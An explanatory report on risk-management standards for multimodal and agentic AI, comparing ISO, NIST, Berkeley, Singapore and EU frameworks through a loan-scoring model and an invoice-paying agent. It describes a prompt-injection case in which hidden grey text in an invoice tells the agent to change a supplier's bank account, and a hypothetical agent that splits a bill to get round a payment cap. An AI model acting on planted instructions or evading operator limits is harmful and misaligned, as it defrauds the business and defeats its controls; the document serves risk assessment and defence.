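# Standards and risk management for multimodal and agentic AI systems

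## What changes when an AI system can see, speak and act

Multimodal AI systems take in or produce images, sound and video as well as text. Agentic AI systems, or agents, pursue a goal by taking actions through software, accounts and machines. Some products do both. Risk management is the process an organisation uses to work out how a system could hurt someone, decide how much of that risk to accept, and address the rest. The process is older than AI and is easiest to apply to a system that does one job. Someone assessing an agent that reads photographs and spends money can still use it, but has to give up several of its usual assumptions.

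### The basic terms

A narrow AI system does one defined task, such as filtering spam or scoring a bank's loan applications. "General-purpose AI" is the opposite, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A multimodal system handles more than one kind of data. For example, someone can photograph a leaking boiler, ask their phone aloud what is wrong with it, and hear an answer.

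An agent does more than answer. Ask a chatbot for trains to Leeds and it lists some; ask an agent and it opens the railway's website, picks a train and pays. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber-defence agency, contains a more technical definition. An agent there has at least one generative model, plus surrounding software that equips the model with tools and lets it carry out actions by itself towards a specified goal. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's name for AI in general since an executive order of October 2026. It does not mean that the system is unusually clever.)

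A tool is any software or equipment that an agent can operate, such as a browser, a payment service or a laboratory robot. Affordances are everything a system can do in its setting, given its tools, permissions, data and network access. They can extend well beyond the assigned task, just as a house-sitter who is asked only to water the plants may also be able to enter the study, drive the car and use the wifi. An assessor has to examine all of a system's affordances, especially those the task doesn't require.

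The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. For example, a software company might train a model that a travel agency puts on a website to sell holidays. One firm can be both developer and deployer.

Hazard, harm and risk have different meanings. A loose stair carpet is a hazard, a possible source of injury or loss. If someone trips on it and breaks a hip, the broken hip is the harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same carpet is a bigger risk in a care home than in a locked attic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that writers on AI often use such terms interchangeably. People who do so can mistake a list of hazards with no likelihoods for a finished risk assessment.

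### The risk-management cycle

The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, applies to any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Its process for managing risk is the useful part here.

Risk management starts with defining the scope, context and criteria, which means deciding which system to assess, what surroundings it operates in and how much risk the organisation will accept. The criteria come before the assessment because an organisation that already knows the results can choose criteria that let almost anything pass. In the assessment, the organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely each event is and what would follow from it, and evaluates the results against the criteria. eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018* explains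 that this evaluation determines the significance and priority of each risk.

After assessment, the organisation treats the risks it found unacceptable by changing the system or the way people use it. It then monitors the results because controls, as ISO notes in its definitions, "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". It uses the findings to revisit earlier steps. Throughout the process, it consults the people concerned and keeps records.

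NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) covers similar ground for AI in particular. (RMF stands for risk management framework, and NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) NIST sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern sets up the people and rules: who is responsible, how much risk the organisation tolerates, what happens when a supplier's system fails.
- Map establishes the context, including the intended purpose, the users, the limits of the system and the people it could affect. By the end an organisation should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
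- Measure tests the system and tracks the risks that Map turned up. Where nobody can measure a risk, NIST wants that written down too.
- Manage sets priorities and chooses a response to each risk, which can be to mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. It also covers switching off a system that misbehaves.

NIST's functions match ISO's steps only roughly. Map covers context and identification, Measure is mostly analysis, and monitoring falls partly under Measure and partly under Manage. Govern applies across the other three. NIST also says that the actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, though most users would start with Map once governance is in place.

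### A loan-scoring system in the cycle

A hypothetical lender uses a model that scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on twenty facts, such as income, debts and years of credit history. A loan officer reads the score and decides whether to approve the loan.

The lender writes down the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance of repayment, and names a manager who is responsible for the model. It also requires that, among people who would repay, the share scoring below the cut-off differ between groups by no more than three percentage points. These steps roughly correspond to the Govern and Map functions.

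Next the lender looks for hazards. One is that the model may underrate people with short credit histories, because most of the old loans it learned from went to people with long ones. The harm would be that a good borrower cannot get a mortgage.

To analyse this, the lender runs the model over 2,000 past borrowers who all repaid, half with long histories and half with short. Of the first thousand, 50 score below the cut-off. Of the second thousand, 120 do. If 3,000 creditworthy people with short histories apply each year, that makes 360 wrongly low scores, where the lower rate would have produced 150. So about 210 extra people a year get a score they did not deserve. (There is a catch. The lender only knows who repaid among the people it lent to, so the figures may not hold for those it turned away.)

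In the evaluation step, the gap between 12% and 5% is seven points, which exceeds the limit of three. The lender then has four options for treatment. It could mitigate the risk by having a second officer review every low score where the history is short, or avoid it by not scoring those applicants. Insurance would transfer the lender's own losses but would not help the applicants. Accepting the gap would mean abandoning the criterion. If the lender chooses the second officer, it then repeats the calculation every quarter, counts how many appeals succeed, and starts the process again if the gap returns.

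US bank regulators have treated generative and agentic models separately from other bank models. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies issued *Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced older guidance on bank models, including a 1997 text on credit scoring. The OCC excluded generative and agentic models from it as "novel and rapidly evolving", then addressed them in November in a separate document for bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026).

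### What no longer holds for an agent

Suppose a manufacturer buys an AI agent that reads photographed invoices and emails, then pays suppliers. The agent uses a general-purpose model that can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry.

The loan model could serve only one fixed purpose. The invoice agent also has a purpose, "keep the suppliers paid", but it chooses steps that nobody specified beforehand. It might email a supplier to query a total, or change an account number in the records. The underlying model has no fixed purpose. Khlaaf argued that the risks of general multimodal models are intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope, because the models have too many possible applications. Khlaaf's remedy comes from automated driving, where engineers specify the conditions in which a car should work and assess it against them. The position paper dates from March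 2023 and considered models, including GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, that mainly produced text and pictures. The argument also applies more strongly to the developer than to the manufacturer, who can partly define an operating envelope by confining the agent to one mailbox and one bank account.

Even fixing the agent's purpose would not be enough to show that it is safe. Khlaaf distinguishes what a system is meant to do from what it must not do in the process. A self-driving car has to get into the correct lane for its turn without forcing other road users to brake or swerve hard. For the invoice agent, the first kind of requirement might be "pay approved invoices by the due date" and the second "never pay an account that no employee has verified". The agent could meet the first requirement but break the second by paying an approved invoice on time to an unverified account.

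Inputs are also harder to check when they are images. The lender can list the allowed values for each of the twenty boxes on the loan form and reject everything else, but nobody can write such a list for photographs. A photographed invoice may be creased, upside down or in Polish, with a thumb over the total or another invoice in the background. Good results on one batch of pictures are a weaker guide to results on the next than an assessor would like, because these systems' abilities are so uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

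A second difference in the inputs matters more for security. Unlike a number in the loan model's "income" box, a sentence in an email may act as an instruction to an agent, because the agent receives both its instructions and the material it reads as ordinary language.

The third assumption was that a person reads the output before anything happens. A loan officer can ignore a score that looks wrong, but the invoice agent's decision sends the money without that check. A voice assistant can likewise quote a caller the wrong fee before any colleague has reviewed it. The OCC gives more weight to whether a system can act without review than to how technically sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026),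 a legal commentary, reports that the OCC's illustrative tiers put real-time credit decisions in the top tier of four and AI-assisted underwriting one tier down.

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's actions helps less than it seems to. A clerk who approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, oversight depends on whether staff have the information, authority and practical ability to step in. Speed can undermine all three, and participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

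Finally, the lender knew almost everyone its model could hurt, because they had filled in a form. The exception is a neighbourhood where nobody can get a mortgage, which suffers as a whole. If the model makes an error, the lender can write to each applicant affected. The people an invoice agent harms can be harder to identify. If it pays one supplier's money to another, the first may be unable to pay its staff. If it forwards a mailbox to a stranger, the emails may name people who have never heard of the manufacturer. Legal 500 notes that the OCC suggests identifying everyone affected after an error, which could be most of the work of responding to an agent's mistake.

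*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, warns that traditional governance frameworks may no longer suffice for agents. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from new frameworks, as they disclose, though RAND had reviewers without such interests check the paper. The OCC, by contrast, tells examiners not to treat AI as a risk category of its own. The OCC seems closer to right about the process, since none of the four failures removes a step from the cycle. But they do make the steps, including monitoring, much more work. Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises that a one-off validation may not be enough where outputs vary from run to run, or where behaviour shifts with a model update or a new prompt. The lender decides when its model changes, whereas the manufacturer may find out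 only after the developer has swapped the model.

### Three routes to harm

The invoice agent can cause harm by accident, through deliberate misuse by its user, or through an attack by an outsider. The three cases differ in whose intention, if anyone's, the harm serves.

In an accident, the agent's action serves nobody's goals. For example, a coffee stain might hide the decimal point in 1,250.00, so the agent pays 125,000. An agent can also cause an accident without misreading anything. Suppose the manufacturer caps single payments at 10,000, a supplier bills for 25,000, and the agent sends three payments of about 8,300, though nobody told it to get round the cap. NIST, NSA and CISA call the serious cases control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an adversary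 directed.

Misuse can cause harm even when the system works perfectly. For example, a clerk could add his cousin to the supplier list and have the agent pay a made-up invoice. The agent would pay the right amount to the right account, so an accuracy test would not detect the fraud. Severe misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, can also happen without any malfunction.

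In an attack, someone outside turns the system against the people who rely on it. For example, a fraudster sends an invoice with a line in pale grey text telling the agent that the supplier has a new bank account and that it should update its records. If the agent complies, this is prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions planted in material it reads. The clerk did nothing wrong and probably didn't see the text. It would still be an attack if the fraudster had stolen the clerk's password instead, although it would look like misuse in the logs.

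NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) instead separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and MeriTalk reports that the institute may split its incident guidance the same way. That division makes sense for a response team, because security staff already deal with intrusions. Someone choosing safeguards also needs to separate misuse from accidents. A confirmation box that asks "Pay 125,000?" will probably catch the coffee stain error, but a dishonest clerk will click yes. The box may or may not catch the grey text, because the clerk sees a familiar supplier and a plausible sum.

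Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, fit none of the three routes. Bengio and colleagues list them alongside malicious use and malfunctions. Systemic risks build up across many systems, so an assessor reviewing a single invoice agent can do little about them.

The routes also change what a failure rate means. Engineers can count how often a hardware part breaks at random, but Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically, from causes in its design. Suppose that testing on ordinary invoices turns up one layout in 10,000 that makes the agent misread the account number. The error would rarely happen by accident, but an attacker who finds the layout will use it on every invoice they send.

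## Choosing the standards to work from

An assessor can choose from dozens of documents, but none is enough alone for a system like the invoice agent. Some describe how an organisation should run itself, others list the risks of one kind of AI, and a few deal with agents. Almost all are voluntary unless a company has agreed in a contract to follow them. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which is law, although its heaviest duties do not apply until December 2027.

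### The ISO standards

ISO publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, which is why their names begin with ISO/IEC.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation plans what it will do, does it, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists controls on matters such as internal responsibilities, data, impact assessment and what to tell the people concerned. The standard suits any organisation that develops or uses AI, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets it.

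ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk by applying the ISO 31000 process to AI. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, covers impact assessment, which examines how a particular AI system could affect people and society. Because both are guidance, an organisation can follow them but cannot be certified against them.

The lender with the loan-scoring model could use all three. It would name a responsible manager and write down its procedures to meet ISO/IEC 42001. It could use ISO/IEC 23894 to help work out how many good borrowers get low scores, and ISO/IEC 42005 to help consider the neighbourhood where nobody can get a mortgage.

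### What a certificate shows

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found the required procedures in place. It does not show how the AI behaves. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, make this point about the standard, and published test results that they cite illustrate it. (The three work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits.)

DecodingTrust, a public set of tests, checked whether a March 2023 version of GPT-4 would reveal people's email addresses that had been included in its prompt. With no examples, the model revealed none. After one example of an AI giving away an address, it did so in 51% of trials, and after three examples, in 84%. A company could have had a privacy policy, a finished impact assessment and a certificate while using that model. The model is old and these tests are no substitute for auditing a live product, but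 an auditor who read only the company's procedures would have missed the leak.

The gap is wider for agents. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls, which are checks that intervene while the agent is working. For an agent that buys goods for a company, Koch notes that software can enforce "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" by looking up the vendor before each order. Software cannot enforce "supplier ranking should remain fair" in this way because someone has to judge what is fair. Koch therefore assigns that requirement to design, periodic audits and human review.

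Koch proposes that the organisation write down, for each control, who acts, what they do, what the action affects, under what condition, what decision the control produces, what record it leaves and who is responsible. An assessor can ask a supplier for these details. For the invoice agent, one entry might state that when the agent tries to pay an account, the payment software checks whether an employee has verified the account, blocks the payment if not, and logs the result for the finance manager. Koch worked from ISO's public summaries rather than the full standards, so individual clauses may be more specific than the paper suggests.

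AIUC-1, a 2025 standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, addresses the agent more directly. Its certification combines an independent audit of the organisation's controls with technical testing, but the test results apply only to the version tested. If the developer of the invoice agent swaps the underlying model a week later, the manufacturer's certificate is for the earlier version.

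Readers of a certificate should check its date, system version and scope, since an organisation can choose to certify only some of its activities. "Aligned with NIST" is a weaker claim than a certificate, because NIST does not certify anyone against its AI framework and a company that uses the phrase has usually assessed itself.

### Profiles for generative and general-purpose AI

A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of system. NIST published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024, for organisations that build or use AI that produces content. It lists twelve risk areas:

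- CBRN information (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear)
- confabulation, where a system states false things with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people and the system work together
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
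- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- the value chain, meaning parts and data from suppliers

NIST suggests actions for each of the twelve areas under its four functions of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The list of areas is a good start for a system that generates pictures or speech, but it is less useful for an agent because none of them covers a system taking the wrong action. An assessor could classify a payment to the wrong supplier under human-AI configuration or information security, but would have to identify that hazard without using the list.

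*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, is mainly for developers of the largest models. It builds on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 and lists minimum steps. A developer should set limits on unacceptable risk, look for foreseeable misuse such as help with weapons, and have people attack the model to find dangerous abilities. The developer should also track important risks that nobody can yet measure, and revisit all these steps before each major decision to proceed.

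One of the steps helps companies divide the work. Each organisation takes on the risks that it knows enough about and is able to address, or that it is much better placed to address than others in the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model can test whether the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. The manufacturer with the invoice agent cannot do that, but it knows which of its employees should be allowed to change a supplier's bank details.

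Barrett and colleagues warn that their profile does not contain all the guidance that industry-specific applications may need. They also list agentic systems among the subjects for future versions.

### Guidance written for agents

The same Berkeley centre published a separate Agentic AI Profile in February 2026. Five of its six authors had worked on the general-purpose profile. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication about advertising, describes the 67-page profile as keeping NIST's four functions and adding risks particular to agents, such as one agent reusing another's false output. It also sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the person only watches. Under the profile, agents at L4 and L5 need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown.

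The profile is voluntary, although PPC Land often writes that it "mandates" a measure. It comes from a university centre, which has no power to mandate anything. The profile also lists several limits: writers on agents use inconsistent categories, many ways of measuring the risks are underdeveloped, and managing an agent's risks takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI. A small firm might use the profile to find questions it had not thought of and still be unable to carry out all of the testing.

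Singapore's framework is easier for such a firm to use. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It has four parts: limiting the risks at the start, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing the agent's users.

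For the manufacturer, that could mean giving the agent one mailbox and one bank account, then deciding which payments a person must approve. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, lists further measures from the framework, including testing whether the agent uses its tools accurately, rolling it out gradually and giving users a contact for when it malfunctions. The manufacturer would also train its clerks so that they can still do the work themselves.

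The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. The ministry called it a "living document", and IMDA updated it in May 2026. An assessor should work from the May text rather than the ministry's announcement or Baker McKenzie's summary, which both describe the January version. The ministry's claim that the framework is a world first is doubtful if private bodies count, because AIUC-1 and an agent profile from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, both date from 2025.

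NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026, is a programme of work, so an organisation cannot conform to it. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out NIST's plans to help industry write standards for agents, support open protocols (shared technical rules that agents and other software use to communicate), and fund research on agent security and identity. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry's standards.

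A related NIST project on identity has produced the most detailed guidance so far. The project covers how a computer system establishes which agent is making a request, on whose behalf and with what authority. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026) reported in February that NIST planned to apply existing identity and access standards to agents that use tools, and had left out language models on their own. NIST received more than 600 responses. On 27 October it published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises.

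Under these principles, an agent has an identity separate from that of the person it works for, so the invoice agent should not log in with a clerk's password. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide to close the gap.

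### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Anyone looking for these American documents now has to search under two names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI). *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the order, which also directs agencies not to acknowledge the old terms. The order keeps the existing federal definition of AI, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article on how NASA is complying. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that outperforms people at every mental task.

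NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, has been renamed CAISSI. The centre's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes work on guidelines and voluntary standards. The centre, which is not a regulator, also makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests AI systems for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

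Project titles have changed too. In February the identity project's title referred to "Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity", and by October the same project's title referred to "Software and SI Agent Identity".

### The AI Act and its draft standards

The AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" AI systems. According to a guide in the National Law Review, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and employment decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines in July from August 2026 and August 2027, but left the duties largely unchanged.

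Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the EU has a separate Code of Practice for those duties.

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the "provider", roughly the developer. The deployer has fewer duties, including human oversight, monitoring and log-keeping. A deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a system or by using it for a high-risk purpose. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

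The Act sorts systems by use, which can give odd results for agents. The lender's model counts as high-risk even though it only produces a number for a loan officer to read. The invoice agent can move money by itself, but paying suppliers is not among the sensitive uses in the guide. The manufacturer could take on a provider's duties if it had the same agent sift job applications.

The Act also leaves much of the technical detail open. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cyber security without defining how to measure them. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is writing standards to supply the detail. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meeting such a standard complies with the duties the standard covers. This presumption of conformity starts only after the European Commission has published a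 reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

A supplier that claims to meet a draft standard therefore has no such presumption, and the draft may change before it is final. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create one either. Before relying on a European standard, an assessor should check whether the *Official Journal* lists it.

### How thinly the frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their own list of risks with 18 existing frameworks to see how well those frameworks deal with agents. For eight broad categories of risk, they recorded whether each framework had a close match, a weaker match or none.

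Five frameworks had a close match in the agentic category. Three are specifically about agents: AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile, and a top-ten list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security group. The other two are IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, an academic catalogue drawn from laws and company policies. The AI Act and NIST's AI framework had weaker matches. The remaining eleven, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the Generative AI Profile, had none. By comparison, twelve frameworks had a close match for privacy.

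In these counts, a framework got a close match for a whole category if it closely matched one sub-category, so a mark for "agentic AI" may reflect only one agent risk. Eticas's auditors did the matching by hand, and the company benefits if clients conclude that the usual standards are not enough. The paper also says that the frameworks with direct coverage all date from 2025 or later, but its own table gives a close match to AIR 2024.

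Environmental impact also had a low count, with close matches in only four frameworks, one fewer than agentic AI. The authors call its coverage "strong but narrower". ISO/IEC 42001 had no match, which is unsurprising because it sets out how an organisation should manage AI and is not meant to list what can go wrong.

Still, the main finding is easy to check against the documents, and it holds for the Generative AI Profile, whose twelve areas don't cover actions. An assessor who uses only that profile and ISO/IEC 42001 has to identify the agent's hazards without a list, so it makes sense to add a document that has one.

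### Do agents need new frameworks?

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) treat AI agents as part of existing cyber security. The argument for this is that an agent is software with an account, and security teams have long controlled accounts. NIST takes a similar view of identity. In Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, NIST calls today's standards the foundation for agents and complains that early users are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing credentials and granting overly broad access.

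This works for much of what could go wrong with the invoice agent. Security teams already use least privilege, the rule that a user or agent gets only the access its task requires. If the agent cannot open the personnel files, a malicious email cannot make it forward them to a stranger.

It works less well when the agent misuses access that it needs. When the invoice agent split a large bill to get round its payment limit, it used its own account, paid the right supplier and kept each payment under the limit. A rule on the daily total paid to each supplier would catch this, but somebody has to foresee the trick, and a list of who may use which system won't help them do that.

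In their October guidance on incidents, the US agencies build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework but have had to add a separate category for control incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains why: in an ordinary cyber security incident the system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI is the source. Cyber security also does little to address an agent that treats job applicants unfairly.

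The Berkeley paper argues that many AI frameworks concentrate on the model, and that this may not be enough for agents. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its surroundings and the other agents it deals with. For example, if the invoice agent's model misreads a total, the result is only an incorrect draft when the agent can't send payments, but the company loses money when it can. *Mind the GAP*, a study cited by Koch, provides some experimental support. It found that a model's safe behaviour in text does not reliably carry over to its use of tools.

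But the argument does not justify starting from scratch. In PPC Land's account, the authors accept that model-centred approaches largely apply to agents, and they kept NIST's structure for their own profile. Their criticism applies best to documents for model developers, including Berkeley's own general-purpose profile, which Barrett and colleagues had reworded to focus more on models and less on the systems that companies build with them. It applies less to NIST's framework or ISO 31000, because under both, the assessor establishes the context, which for an agent includes its tools.

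New frameworks also add to the confusion over terms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, citing the MIT AI Risk Repository, report that at least 74 lists of AI risks already exist, and the lists use inconsistent terms. Berkeley defines six levels of autonomy, while Google Cloud sorts agents into five levels by complexity. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a product is "level 4" unless the supplier names the scale.

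The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted favoured a risk-management framework for agents, but ranked it only tenth among AI security priorities for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked rules for what agents are allowed to do, which are closer to ordinary security work, third for importance.

An organisation should manage agent risks through its existing process, as the Five Eyes agencies advise, rather than build a second one with its own staff and risk register. But the existing process needs new content, as the Berkeley paper argues, because teams used to ordinary software or to single models will not have all of an agent's hazards on their lists.

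### Choosing by role and system

The choice depends mainly on whether the organisation builds or uses the system, and on what the system can do. The table gives a starting point for each case.

| Role and system | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a narrow system | ISO/IEC 23894 or NIST's AI framework | ISO/IEC 42005 if the system affects people's money, work or rights |
| Deployer of a multimodal system that only produces content | NIST's Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42005 |
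| Deployer of an agent | Singapore's framework, May 2026 version | OWASP's list of agent risks and NIST's identity principles |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Berkeley's general-purpose profile | NIST's Generative AI Profile |
| Developer of an agent | Berkeley's Agentic AI Profile | NIST's identity principles, and AIUC-1 if customers want a certificate |

The AI Act comes before any of these for an organisation that sells or uses AI in the EU, or whose system's output people use there. Whichever row applies, an organisation can add ISO/IEC 42001 to show customers that it manages AI in an orderly way. If a system fits two rows, the assessor needs the standards from both. For example, the invoice agent reads photographs and acts, so the manufacturer should go through the Generative AI Profile's list after finishing Singapore's framework.

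The manufacturer might first spend an hour checking Annex III to confirm that paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. It would then use Singapore's framework to set the agent's limits and OWASP's list to look for hazards it had missed, and enter the results in its existing risk register. It has no reason to work through Berkeley's general-purpose profile, because it cannot test the underlying model for dangerous abilities. Instead, it can ask the model's developer who ran those tests and on which version.

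## Describing the system before assessing it

Once the manufacturer has chosen its standards, it has to write down what it is assessing. Every later step depends on this description. If it leaves out a tool, nobody will test the tool or look for the harms it could cause.

### Why the model is not enough

Because an agent's risk depends on its tools and surroundings as well as its model, the description has to cover the whole system. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose assessing each deployment, which means an agent as one organisation has set it up. (Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the paper is a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons.) They point out that an agent in a test environment with read-only access is a different risk from the same product with live credentials. To identify a deployment, they record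 at least:

- the model and its version
- the harness, meaning the software that runs the model and applies the organisation's settings
- the tools, credentials and roles
- the environment in which the system runs
- the person accountable for it
- the time at which this configuration was in force

A supplier's test results are still useful evidence under this scheme, but they cannot replace an assessment of the deployment.

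### What to list

The inventory starts with each kind of input and output. It should also note who can supply each input, since a scan from the company's own post room deserves more trust than a photograph emailed by a stranger.

Tools and permissions need separate entries. "Accounting software" names a tool but doesn't show whether the agent can read one supplier's record or rewrite all of them. The assessor should check what the agent's account allows, because the paperwork may be wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access while the credential permits changes, a conflict that their proposed profile would show.

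Memory matters because an agent that keeps notes between tasks can reveal them later or act on something false that it stored weeks ago. For network access, the assessor lists every route by which data can enter or leave, because an agent with no web browser can still send a file to anyone if it has email.

If the system includes several agents, the inventory has to cover what they can do together. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so the system can carry out a sequence that no single agent can.

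The people affected include many who never use the system. Khlaaf lists the subjects of a model and the subjects of its data separately from its users. For the loan-scoring model, the loan officer is the user, the applicant is the subject of the model, and past borrowers are subjects of the data.

Finally, the assessor marks which actions the organisation can undo. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. A draft is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to reverse, and a transfer of funds is irreversible. On reversibility alone, they rate an unsupervised agent that only reads as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. But they leave data leaks and theft out of the comparison. An assessor should include them, because the organisation can't undo a leak once someone has read the file.

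### Autonomy levels

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) summarises a five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang that describes each level by the user's role. The scale ends with a user who only observes, as the Berkeley profile's six levels do, but its roles help describe the levels in between. The table uses these roles for L1 to L5 and adds Berkeley's L0.

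| Level | The user's role | How an invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Has direct control | A clerk reads the invoice and pays it |
| L1 | Operator, who directs every action | The clerk tells the agent to read one invoice, then to fill in one form |
| L2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | The clerk and the agent plan the day's payments and each handle some |
| L3 | Consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences | The agent runs the payments but asks which overdue supplier matters most |
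| L4 | Approver, whom the agent asks only in specified risky cases | The agent pays by itself but asks about very large invoices |
| L5 | Observer, who can only monitor | The agent pays everything and the clerk reads the log |

The two scales may not match at every level, so an assessor should write down what the agent does as well as the number.

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how people review its actions in practice as well as on its settings. Hsu and colleagues use their own scale, which ranks an agent that needs approval for every important action below one that asks for help only when unsure. To claim the lower rank, an organisation needs approval logs showing that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent moves up a tier, whatever its settings. This seems right, though it means an organisation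 can't settle the level until the agent has been running for a while.

### The GovTech Singapore framework

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework takes an organisation from a description to a list of risks. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, developed it at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It is separate from IMDA's framework. (It also shares the abbreviation ARC with the TrustX framework, so a supplier that claims to have "done an ARC assessment" should say which.)

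The organisation first describes the components of each agent: its model, tools, instructions and memory. It then describes the design, which covers how agents connect to one another, what each may access, and how the organisation monitors and traces their actions.

The third part is capabilities, the actions the system can carry out by itself. The framework sorts thirteen capabilities into three groups. The cognitive group covers planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools. The interaction group has seven, including handling images and sound, sending official messages without human oversight, and making business transactions. The operational group covers running code, managing files and data, and managing computer systems. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because several tools can do the same job and one tool can do many jobs.

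The organisation then looks up the risks attached to each element. Every risk in the register combines an element, a way it can fail, and the resulting hazard. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, keeps those that reach its thresholds on both, and applies the controls listed for them.

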